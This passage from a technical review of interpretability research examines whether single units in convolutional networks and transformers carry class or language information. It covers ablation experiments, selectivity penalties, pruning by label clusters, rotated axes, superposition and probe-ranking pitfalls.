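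Deleting units in groups gives clearer results. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly deleted whichever unit in the fifth layer lowered accuracy on that class most when removed. Averaged over classes, deleting five units lowered accuracy by 28 points and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, from an initial average of about 50%. Deleting random units had a negligible effect. The drops may be somewhat overstated if the same test images served both to choose the units and to measure the damage, but the difference between chosen and random units is very large. Each class evidently depends on a small group of units, even though few of those units are indispensable alone.

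When Amjad and colleagues deleted units one at a time, they confirmed that selective units weren't especially important. When they deleted many units together, however, the results suggested that selectivity is what *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes as "mildly beneficial".

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and some for none. Several features were present in more than one unit. The network recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original performance even after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers.

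### Training against selectivity

All deletion experiments are also limited because the rest of the network was trained with the deleted unit in place. They show what happens when a trained network loses a selective unit, but not whether a network could have learned the task without one.

Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by changing the training objective. They added the average class selectivity index to the usual cross-entropy loss:

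$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},\qquad \mu_{SI}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l}SI_{u}.$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $L$ is the number of convolutional layers and $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective.

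They trained three convolutional networks, with 20 training runs per setting. Tiny ImageNet is a set of reduced photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
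| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest setting. Silent units didn't explain the drop, because most units were active for at least 80% of inputs even after accuracy had clearly declined.

A network could reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the same information. Second, they searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity index, and this maximum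 fell as the penalty grew.

However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. This is expected near a linear head, which works only if some weighted sum of units separates each label from the others. The penalty can make single units in these layers less selective, but each layer as a whole still has to separate the labels.

A network could also satisfy the penalty partly by raising the baseline of its units, because the index depends on where zero lies. This possibility is harder to rule out, but Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity also fell by a different measure, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the experiment shows only that a classifier can do without units with a high *index*, not that it can do without units that carry class information. In Morcos and colleagues' networks, batch normalization lowered the index but raised mutual information,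 so a lower index does not necessarily mean less class information.

Selectivity may also have benefits that don't show up in accuracy on clean images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, found that ResNet18 and ResNet20 networks with lower selectivity did better on images with naturalistic corruptions, by up to 4 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet. But these networks did worse on adversarial images, which an attacker changes slightly in whichever direction most increases the loss.

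Their explanation is that spreading class information over more units dilutes the effect of ordinary, untargeted corruption. But low-selectivity networks also reacted more strongly to small changes in the input, and adversarial attacks exploit that sensitivity. Whether selective units are useful therefore depends partly on the images the classifier will receive.

### The first epoch of training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces selective units if a network can do without them. They trained ResNet-50, whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured selectivity after each epoch.

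Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last module.

They also deleted units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, this did more relative damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in the second module. Deleting units in random order did more damage in these modules at every stage. In the last module, deleting the most selective units first did more damage than random deletion throughout training. This module is closest to the output, so it is the best counterpart to the final blocks in which Koresh and colleagues and Rosner and colleagues measured single units.

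To test whether the early rise in selectivity matters, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty to the first three modules at a strength of $\alpha=-20$. Applying the penalty from the start clearly lowered the network's final accuracy, but introducing it after one epoch or later lowered accuracy only slightly. Networks penalised from the start could recover if the penalty ended after the first few epochs, but recovery took more than 20 further epochs. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

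Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a shortcut. Early in training, the first and last modules have very similar activations, so the later layers may rely on crude class signals that the early layers pass on. Selective units in the early layers of a finished network would be left over from this phase. The timing result supports the idea, but a strong penalty on a freshly initialised network could disrupt training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At $\alpha=-1$, the penalty's starting time made little difference. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the units would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

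### What researchers have tested in transformers

No one seems to have repeated the selectivity penalty experiment in a transformer classifier. The formula would need changing, because the index can leave the 0-to-1 range when class means are negative, and training could then drive the penalty term towards minus infinity. A penalty based on the distances between class means, relative to the spread within classes, would avoid this.

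Removal experiments are more common, though they usually remove groups of units from language models. For example, Haider and colleagues zeroed units in GPT-2, which cut accuracy on one class by about 80 points. Results from older language models were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which deleting units selective for linguistic features did more harm than deleting other units, and another in which deleting Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit had no clear effect.

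Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, chose units by their estimated effect on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. They studied feedforward units in three language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They shuffled each question's answer options to make three versions and summed each unit's effect across them, which made them less likely to choose units that merely favour the letter "A". They then silenced units by setting them to zero or excited them by doubling their values.

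Some units supported correct answers and others worked against them, so exciting the first group while silencing the second should improve performance most. Li and colleagues report that they controlled the models' performance better than earlier methods did. But their units needn't be selective for any label, since a unit can help with every question equally. The experiment shows that small sets of transformer units can matter, but it provides little evidence on whether selective units matter more.

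### Language as a label

A closer parallel uses the language of a text as its label. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on the feedforward units of Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, using seven languages. The researchers first estimated how each unit's activations are distributed in each language. For languages $k$ and $k'$, with distributions $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, they computed the overlap

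$$S[k,k']=\int \min\!\big(p^k(v),\,p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. They then split the seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups was as small as possible. If this overlap was low enough, they assigned the unit to the languages in the smaller group. A unit can thus belong to one language or to a set of languages, much as a unit in a label-response matrix can have a cluster of one label or several.

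To test the assignment, they replaced the activations of all units assigned to a language with those units' average activations on the other languages, then measured the rise in loss for each language separately. In Llama, the loss rose by an average of 1.198 for that language and 0.006 for the others. With natural logarithms, a rise of 1.198 means that the probability the model gives the actual next token falls by a factor of about 3.3.

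The replacement necessarily changes a language unit's activation by a large amount, and any change that large might do damage. To check this, the researchers moved the same number of other units in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013 for both the target language and the others, so the damage evidently depends on which units change.

Chinese was an exception, since replacing the units assigned to it alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by just 0.01. About 93% of the units associated with Chinese belonged to sets of languages, most often Chinese with Japanese, which share many characters. Replacing the 232 units assigned to that pair raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese, which supports grouping units by sets of languages. Llama would have appeared to have almost no units for Chinese in a search for single-language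 units only.

The sign of the activation also mattered. An older method, which counts how often a unit's activation is positive in each language, found 61 English units, and replacing them did not measurably damage English. Replacing the units found by the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of the units assigned to English had a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts positive activations can't find them. The thresholded label-response matrix has a milder version of this limitation, since it can register labels with a negative mean but discards negative fields.

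The effect extended beyond the loss to task accuracy. On a reading test with four answer options, Llama's accuracy, initially 47%, fell by an average of 4.9 points in the target language but didn't fall in the others. On school mathematics, it fell by 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 in the others.

These results agree with the class-by-class damage that Zhou and colleagues found in convolutional networks and extend that finding to sets of labels. However, they concern large groups of units. Llama had 2,972 single-language units, an average of more than 400 per language. Language is also an unusually broad label that affects nearly every token, whereas a label such as "otter" applies to one image in a hundred. The same test would be easy to run in CCT-7/3x1. One could take all units with "otter" on the diagonal of their label-response matrices, replace their values with their averages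 over other labels, and count the errors for each of the 100 labels.

### Pruning by clusters

Kanter's group has tested its matrices by removing connections instead of units. In the head of CCT-7/3x1, Koresh and colleagues kept only each unit's weights to labels whose diagonal entries exceeded a threshold, then briefly retrained the head. A threshold of 0.4 left an average of 5.6 of each unit's 100 weights.

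Meir and colleagues had already pruned the heads of two convolutional networks this way. Tzach and colleagues extended the method to hidden layers, where two units or filters stay connected only if they share at least one label. All the networks in the table classify CIFAR-100, and the pruned networks were retrained before their accuracy was measured.

| Where | Weights removed | Accuracy before | After pruning by labels | After random pruning |
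|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT-7/3x1, head | at least 80% | 80.9% | about 80.9% | not given |
| CCT-7/3x1, head | 94.4% | 80.9% | 77% | 53% |
| VGG-16, head on layer 10 | 95% | 75.2% | 75.2% | not given |
| EfficientNet-B0, head | 96% | 86.7% | 87.3% | not given |
| VGG-11, six layers | 50–95% per layer | 76% | 76% | 61% or 68% |
| VGG-16, between two fully connected layers | 99% | 75% | 75% | not given |

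For VGG-11, randomly removing whole connections between filters gave 61%, and randomly removing individual weights gave 68%. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that the small gain for EfficientNet-B0 might also come from different training settings without pruning. Koresh and colleagues also pruned the attention and feedforward layers in block 7 of CCT-7/3x1 from about 524,000 weights to 93,000 and recovered the original accuracy.

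The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks. Tzach and colleagues' own VGG-11 lacks those two fully connected layers and is slightly more accurate than VGG-16, so the layers contribute little to begin with.

The comparison in the head of CCT-7/3x1 is more informative. With 5.6 weights per unit, an average label draws on only about 14 of the 256 units. Choosing those units by their diagonal entries gives 77% accuracy and choosing them at random gives 53%, so some units are clearly much more useful for a label than others. But 53% is still far above the 1% for guessing, so information about each label must be spread widely over the layer.

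None of this tests the clusters, because the pruning rule uses only the diagonal entries and would remove the same weights however the labels were grouped.

It is also uncertain whether the class means contribute anything. In a head without biases, a diagonal entry is a weight times a class mean, so large weights tend to pass the threshold. Magnitude pruning, a standard method, keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. The two rules often agree because training matches a unit's weights to its class means. For the five-label unit from the earlier sections, a threshold of 0.4 keeps the weights to A, B and E, which are also its three largest by magnitude.

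Random pruning is a weak baseline for this reason. If a unit's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest 5.6% of them account for about 30% of the sum of their squares, while a random 5.6% account for only 5.6%. Any rule that favours large weights should easily beat random removal. Other experiments suggest that weight size is a serious rival explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall damage from deleting it and the largest drop for any one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also connects a unit's importance with the distribution of its incoming weights.

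Neither Koresh and colleagues nor Tzach and colleagues report a comparison with magnitude pruning. Tzach and colleagues state that their method outperforms other techniques, but they tested it only against random removal and a variant of their own method. A simple test would be to keep as many weights for each unit as the diagonal rule keeps, choose them by magnitude alone, and retrain for the same number of epochs. If accuracy in CCT-7/3x1 again reached 77%, using class means to choose the weights would have no accuracy advantage over using magnitude.

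Tzach and colleagues' variant casts further doubt on whether the learned labels are special. Before training VGG-11, they assigned each filter an arbitrary set of labels, from 12 per filter in layer 5 down to 7 in layer 10, and connected filters only if their sets overlapped. In the head, this amounts to removing 93% of the weights without looking at any activations. The network still reached 75.7%, compared with 76% for the full network. Training can evidently adapt a network to almost any reasonable assignment of labels if the connections are in place from the start. A fair comparison for this variant would be a network trained from the start with random connections in every layer, because the random pruning that did so much harm took place after training, with only a short time to recover.

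Tzach and colleagues report surprisingly low accuracies in this network's intermediate layers, with 45% at layer 5, 19% at layer 6 and 23% at layer 9, compared with 60%, 65% and 76% in the ordinary network. If they measured both networks in the same way, a classifier can reach nearly full accuracy without the steady improvement from layer to layer that Kanter's group regards as the mechanism of successful learning.

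## Whether a single coordinate is the right thing to interpret

A hidden state is a point in a space with a few hundred dimensions, and each unit is one axis of that space. Measuring units one at a time is informative only if those particular axes matter to the network's computation. There is good reason to think they do in some parts of a transformer, but very little reason in others.

### Turning the axes

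Let $z$ be the pooled hidden state and $W$ the classifier head's weights. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns the axes without changing any lengths or angles, so $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. If we turn the hidden state with $Q$ and turn the weights to match, the scores stay the same:

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qz)+b=Wz+b .$$

The two classifiers agree on every input, but each unit of the second is a mixture of the first one's units.

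An example with two units and two labels shows how rotating the axes affects the measures. The mean hidden state is (1, 0) for otter images and (0, 1) for rose images. The head has no biases, and its weights for each label equal that label's mean hidden state. Within each label, the two units vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the new units $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$.

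| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean for otter | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Mean for rose | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Size of $d'$ between the labels | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| AUC for the favoured label | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.3 | {otter} | {rose} | {otter, rose} | {otter} and {rose} |

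On the original axes, the code is localist, with one unit per label. After the rotation, one unit cannot distinguish the labels, and the other distinguishes them better than either original unit did. The average number of labels in a unit's clusters doubles from one to two, although no prediction has changed. In this example, the squared $d'$ values sum to 8 on both sets of axes, so the rotation only redistributes the information among the units.

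The choice of axes does not affect quantities that combine all the units, such as the total average field from label $i$ to output $j$, $\sum_k W_{jk}\mu_{k,i}$. Adding the two units' matrices before dividing by the largest entry gives 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, both before and after the rotation.

Attention heads fall between these cases. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so one can rotate its 64 coordinates and reverse the rotation in the output projection without affecting the attention weights. Units from different heads can't be mixed this way, because each head has its own attention weights. Rotation within a head would therefore not change the whole-head matrices that Gross and colleagues computed. It might change the results of Koresh and colleagues' rule for assigning labels to heads, because that rule counts clusters in single-unit matrices.

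### Comparing units with random directions

The rotation argument suggests using random directions as a control. For a direction $r$ of length 1, $r\cdot z$ replaces the unit's activation and $r\cdot w_j$ replaces its weight to label $j$, where $w_j$ is the vector of the head's weights to that label. Researchers can therefore compute a label-response matrix for any direction without retraining. If the units' matrices are clearer than those of random directions, the axes are special. If the two sets of matrices look alike, the results describe the hidden space as a whole and would be similar for other axes.

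Neither Koresh and colleagues nor Rosner and colleagues describe this control in their methods or main results. Rosner and colleagues compared groups of units from one attention head with groups drawn from all twelve, but both kinds of group contained ordinary units.

The control matters for their main claim. They argue that if all the heads in a layer started with identical weights and training involved no randomness, the heads would stay identical and the model would learn almost nothing. Random starting weights break this symmetry and let each head learn different words. Rosner and colleagues extend the idea to single units, which each recognise a few words or labels.

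But a random direction in the hidden space would probably favour a few labels too, since the earlier calculations with random numbers gave about as many recognised labels and diagonal entries as the trained units have.

The debate about random directions is older in image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they found "no distinction" between single units in the later layers and random combinations of them. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations rather than in individual units.

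In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they compared the image regions with the highest 0.5% of activations with the marked regions. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the two sets of regions was more than 4% of the total area they covered.

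Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 axes at random and repeated the count. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer held the same information. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The original axes of that layer are therefore special, at least for these concepts. A unit needed only a small overlap to count as a detector, but the same threshold applied to the rotated axes. The result may not hold for a transformer's block outputs, because AlexNet applies a ReLU to each convolutional unit separately.

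### Why some axes are special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the architecture, such as an activation function, sets those axes apart. For example, if two units have the values 1 and −1, a ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45° first, the values become 0 and −1.41, the ReLU outputs 0 for both, and rotating back gives 0 and 0 instead of 1 and 0.

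In a transformer's feedforward hidden layer, GELU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units during training. One could still rotate the axes after the GELU and adjust the next layer to match without changing the predictions. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis like this one lets features align with units but doesn't guarantee it.

Block outputs belong to the residual stream, the running sum that the skip connections carry from block to block. Each layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps, which could be adjusted to compensate for almost any change of axes. In theory, the stream's coordinates should therefore be no more meaningful than random directions.

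In practice, they aren't entirely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values. To measure this without choosing a cutoff, they calculated the kurtosis of each token's vector $x$,

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2\right)^2},$$

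where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\bar x$ is their average. If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of about 3. A single large coordinate raises it sharply. If 1,279 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random turn would spread that value over all the coordinates, at about 0.56 each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

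The kurtosis in the model was far above 3, and a random turn reduced it to almost exactly 3. The three researchers then looked for the cause:

- Layer normalization was an obvious suspect, because it scales each coordinate separately and subtracts the average over coordinates. They replaced it with a version that works identically on any axes. The model performed just as well, and the extreme values remained.
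- Rounding errors could make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But turning the trained model's axes barely changed its loss, and models trained with built-in random turns performed as well as the original.
- The optimizer was the main remaining suspect. Adam, a common training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which favours the axes in which the weights are stored.

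They only tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam, but a follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In that post, a language model with 12 million parameters had no privileged basis in its residual stream when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

A few coordinates of a block output can thus be special, but this is apparently a side effect of training, since models work equally well without them. Such a coordinate can still be useful for classification, like the outlier dimensions that Rudman and colleagues tested. In GPT-2, the same three outlier dimensions stood out before and after fine-tuning. But high kurtosis shows only that some coordinates have extreme values. It doesn't show that the other several hundred are more meaningful than random directions, or that any of them follows a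 label.

Measuring the kurtosis of CCT-7/3x1 or BERT-6 requires no training. A value near 3 at the block outputs would strengthen the case against interpreting single units there, but wouldn't settle the question, because normally distributed features can also give a kurtosis of 3 on meaningful axes.

### More features than units

Special axes don't help much if the network has more features to store than it has axes. It can store these features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two hidden units and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

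Suppose the five features are fur, petals, a dial, a tyre and feathers. In a regular pentagon, the two units respond as follows:

| Unit | fur | petals | dial | tyre | feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Unit 2 responds positively to petals and dials, so it would appear selective for both roses and clocks. This can happen even if roses and clocks have nothing in common, because the petal and dial features have neighbouring directions.

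The network can still separate them. It detects fur by measuring how far the hidden state lies along the fur direction. Fur alone gives 1, petals or feathers alone give 0.31, and a dial or a tyre gives −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves a signal only for fur. The method fails when petals and feathers appear together, because their contributions add up to 0.62 and produce a false fur signal. Superposition therefore works better for rare features, which appear together less often. If petals and feathers occur independently, they appear together in 1% of inputs when each is present in 10%, and in 25% when each is present in half.

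Class labels suit this arrangement even better, because each input has exactly one label. With five labels arranged in a pentagon, the correct label would always score 1 and the others at most 0.31, so a linear head could identify all five labels from two units without error.

But these classifiers have fewer labels than units. CCT-7/3x1 has 100 labels and 256 units, and the FewRel classifier has 64 labels and 768 units. Each network could give every label its own unit, so the number of labels alone can't explain why units respond to several of them. If superposition is responsible, the features that outnumber the units must be finer than labels, such as textures, shapes or turns of phrase. In masked-word prediction, however, most of the 30,522 possible words can't have their own unit.

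The toy models also suggest which features will share a unit, since features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. If the same holds for labels, a signed unit aligned with such a pair would respond positively to one label and negatively to the other, giving its label-response matrix two clusters. The grouping depends on which features occur together in the data, so different networks trained on the same data may form the same mixtures. A unit that recurs in several networks could therefore still have more than one meaning.

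At a block output, most units would probably be mixtures of features even without superposition, because little pushes features to line up with the axes. The feedforward hidden layer does push features to line up with the axes, but many units there still respond to unrelated things, possibly because of superposition.

There is evidence of such mixing in large models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 feedforward units in GPT-2 XL, then tried to predict the unit's activations from the description alone. Only about 1,000 units (0.3%) scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A low score can also mean that GPT-4 described the unit badly or predicted its activations poorly, so the true share of units with one clear meaning may be higher.

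*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". It also reports that many of the features researchers extract as directions have a much clearer single meaning than units do, and that some of these features influence the model's behaviour.

### One unit, several apparent meanings

Even a convincing description of a unit may hold only for the dataset used to produce it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran the sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it and took the class token's 768-unit vector from the last layer.

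Unit 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each source. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 units and 33 random directions. For each unit or direction, they took the ten sentences from one source that had the highest values. They added 29 sets of ten random sentences for comparison. Two annotators judged whether each set had a common pattern. The annotators knew each set's source, but not whether its sentences were random or chosen for their high values.

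| What the sets came from | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns are real in the sense that random sentences rarely have them. But units were no better than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts for a block output. The samples were small, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The annotated units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

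Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the hidden space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction as a whole doesn't encode what they share. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

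They also found evidence of more general meanings. For each unit and each of 915 common tokens, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, it did for 23% to 30% of the unit-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four sources. That is far more than chance would produce if the sources were independent, but most of the trends in any one source don't carry over to all the others.

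A label-response matrix uses every input instead of the top ten, so it doesn't rely only on extreme sentences, but it still comes from one dataset. A matrix from FewRel shows how a unit responds to Wikipedia sentences that express 64 relations. The same unit might group relations differently in novels or news reports.

The evidence on feedforward units is less direct. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units that promote one next token may avoid the illusion, because their effect on the output is the same in any context. The prompts that activated them most came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a unit activated most strongly only in one kind of text. Dravid and colleagues' JavaScript units, which looked alike on one dataset and behaved very differently on another, were also feedforward units,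 so having special axes does not by itself prevent the illusion.

### When a ranking of units misleads

Researchers often train a probe to read some property from the hidden state, use it to rank the units, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe predicts the property from only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that this method confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

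They studied grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number in a multilingual version of BERT. With nine languages and three layers, this gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They compared three rankings of the 768 units:

- *Linear* uses the size of the weights in a linear classifier.
- *Gaussian* assumes normally distributed activations and repeatedly adds the unit that improves its classifier most.
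- *Probeless* trains no classifier and simply adds up the differences between a unit's class means, $\sum_{z,z'}|\mu_{k,z}-\mu_{k,z'}|$.

Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier so that they could judge rankings and classifiers separately. They also tried random rankings and each ranking in reverse. In about half of the 156 combinations, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. A high score in these cases reflects the classifier rather than the ranking. The Gaussian classifier, for instance, did well partly by memorising which words had which label.

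They also argue that a network need not use the information a probe finds. To test whether it does, they changed the top-ranked units and looked at which word the model then predicted. They wanted to change only the property being studied, such as tense, so that "makes" became "made". Setting units to zero didn't work well, perhaps partly because of redundancy, and in most cases the model tolerated the loss of 200 to 400 units. Shifting the units' activations from one label's average towards another's worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units in the probeless ranking produced the right word with the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing them never did.

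The probeless ranking usually did best in this test, although it was rarely best for classification. The units most useful to a probe are therefore not always the ones the model uses most.

The roughly 50 gender units were coordinates of a layer's output, where the rotation argument applies, so the result does not show that the model stores gender in special units. If the difference between the two class means pointed in a random direction, the 50 largest of its 768 coordinates would still account for about a third of its squared length, compared with 6.5% for 50 random coordinates. A ranking can therefore easily beat random choice on any axes. Repeating the experiment on rotated axes would show whether the original axes are any better.

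The same caution applies to label-response matrices, because the new head that Koresh and colleagues trained on frozen blocks is a probe. Each matrix's diagonal entries combine the weights used in the linear ranking with the class means used in the probeless ranking. To test whether the original network uses the units with large otter entries, one could shift their activations from the otter average to the seal average and count how many otters the network then classifies as seals.

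Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a similar distinction in philosophical terms. He argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and changing it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts, but he thinks there is only very weak evidence that single units represent them, because the units often meet neither condition well.

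### Feedforward units and sparse autoencoder features

Objections like these have led many researchers to interpret learned features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. It can learn several times as many features as there are units, so in principle it can separate features that share a unit. But it requires extra training, its reconstruction is never perfect, and its features can also have more than one meaning. Feldhus and Kopf cite tests in which such features did worse than simple linear probes.

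*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, provides the strongest recent case for returning to units, though only to those in the feedforward hidden layer. It looks for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can do a task by themselves. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B has to choose the right form of a verb, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers estimated how much each unit at each token position contributed to the choice, kept those that contributed most, and replaced all other activations with their averages. If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit's faithfulness is

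$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}}-m_{\text{empty}}},$$

where "empty" means that every activation is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. As a further check, they did the reverse and averaged out only the circuit, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

Circuit size depended heavily on the choice of axes. Circuits of feedforward hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the coordinates of the feedforward layer's output. With a standard method for estimating contributions, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With a newer method called RelP, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect results, and the autoencoder features no longer had an advantage. That count of 200 includes a unit once for each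 token position where it appears, so the number of distinct units may be smaller. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Single units could also affect the model's answer. For 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers scaled the activation of one unit in layer 23 up or down. In most cases, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

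This supports the idea of a privileged basis, since only one linear map separates the hidden layer from the layer's output. But that map also reduces the number of coordinates, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the axes alone. Randomly rotating the hidden activations and searching for circuits again would isolate that effect.

The result is also compatible with superposition, since a task may need only 200 units even if each takes part in many other tasks. For the question about Dallas, the search found 257 units, and the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

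The finding may not apply to the classifiers of Kanter's group. Llama generates text, and its feedforward units multiply two values, which the researchers think may encourage sparse circuits. CCT-7/3x1 uses a plain GELU instead. Its feedforward units have simpler label-response matrices than its block outputs, but the near absence of negative values may partly explain this, and the signal-to-noise ratios are similar. If the feedforward axes are also special in this network, randomly rotating the 512 activations after the GELU should give noisier matrices with a lower signal-to-noise ratio. If the ratio stayed the same, the simpler matrices would be weak evidence that single units are the right thing to interpret in CCT-7/3x1.
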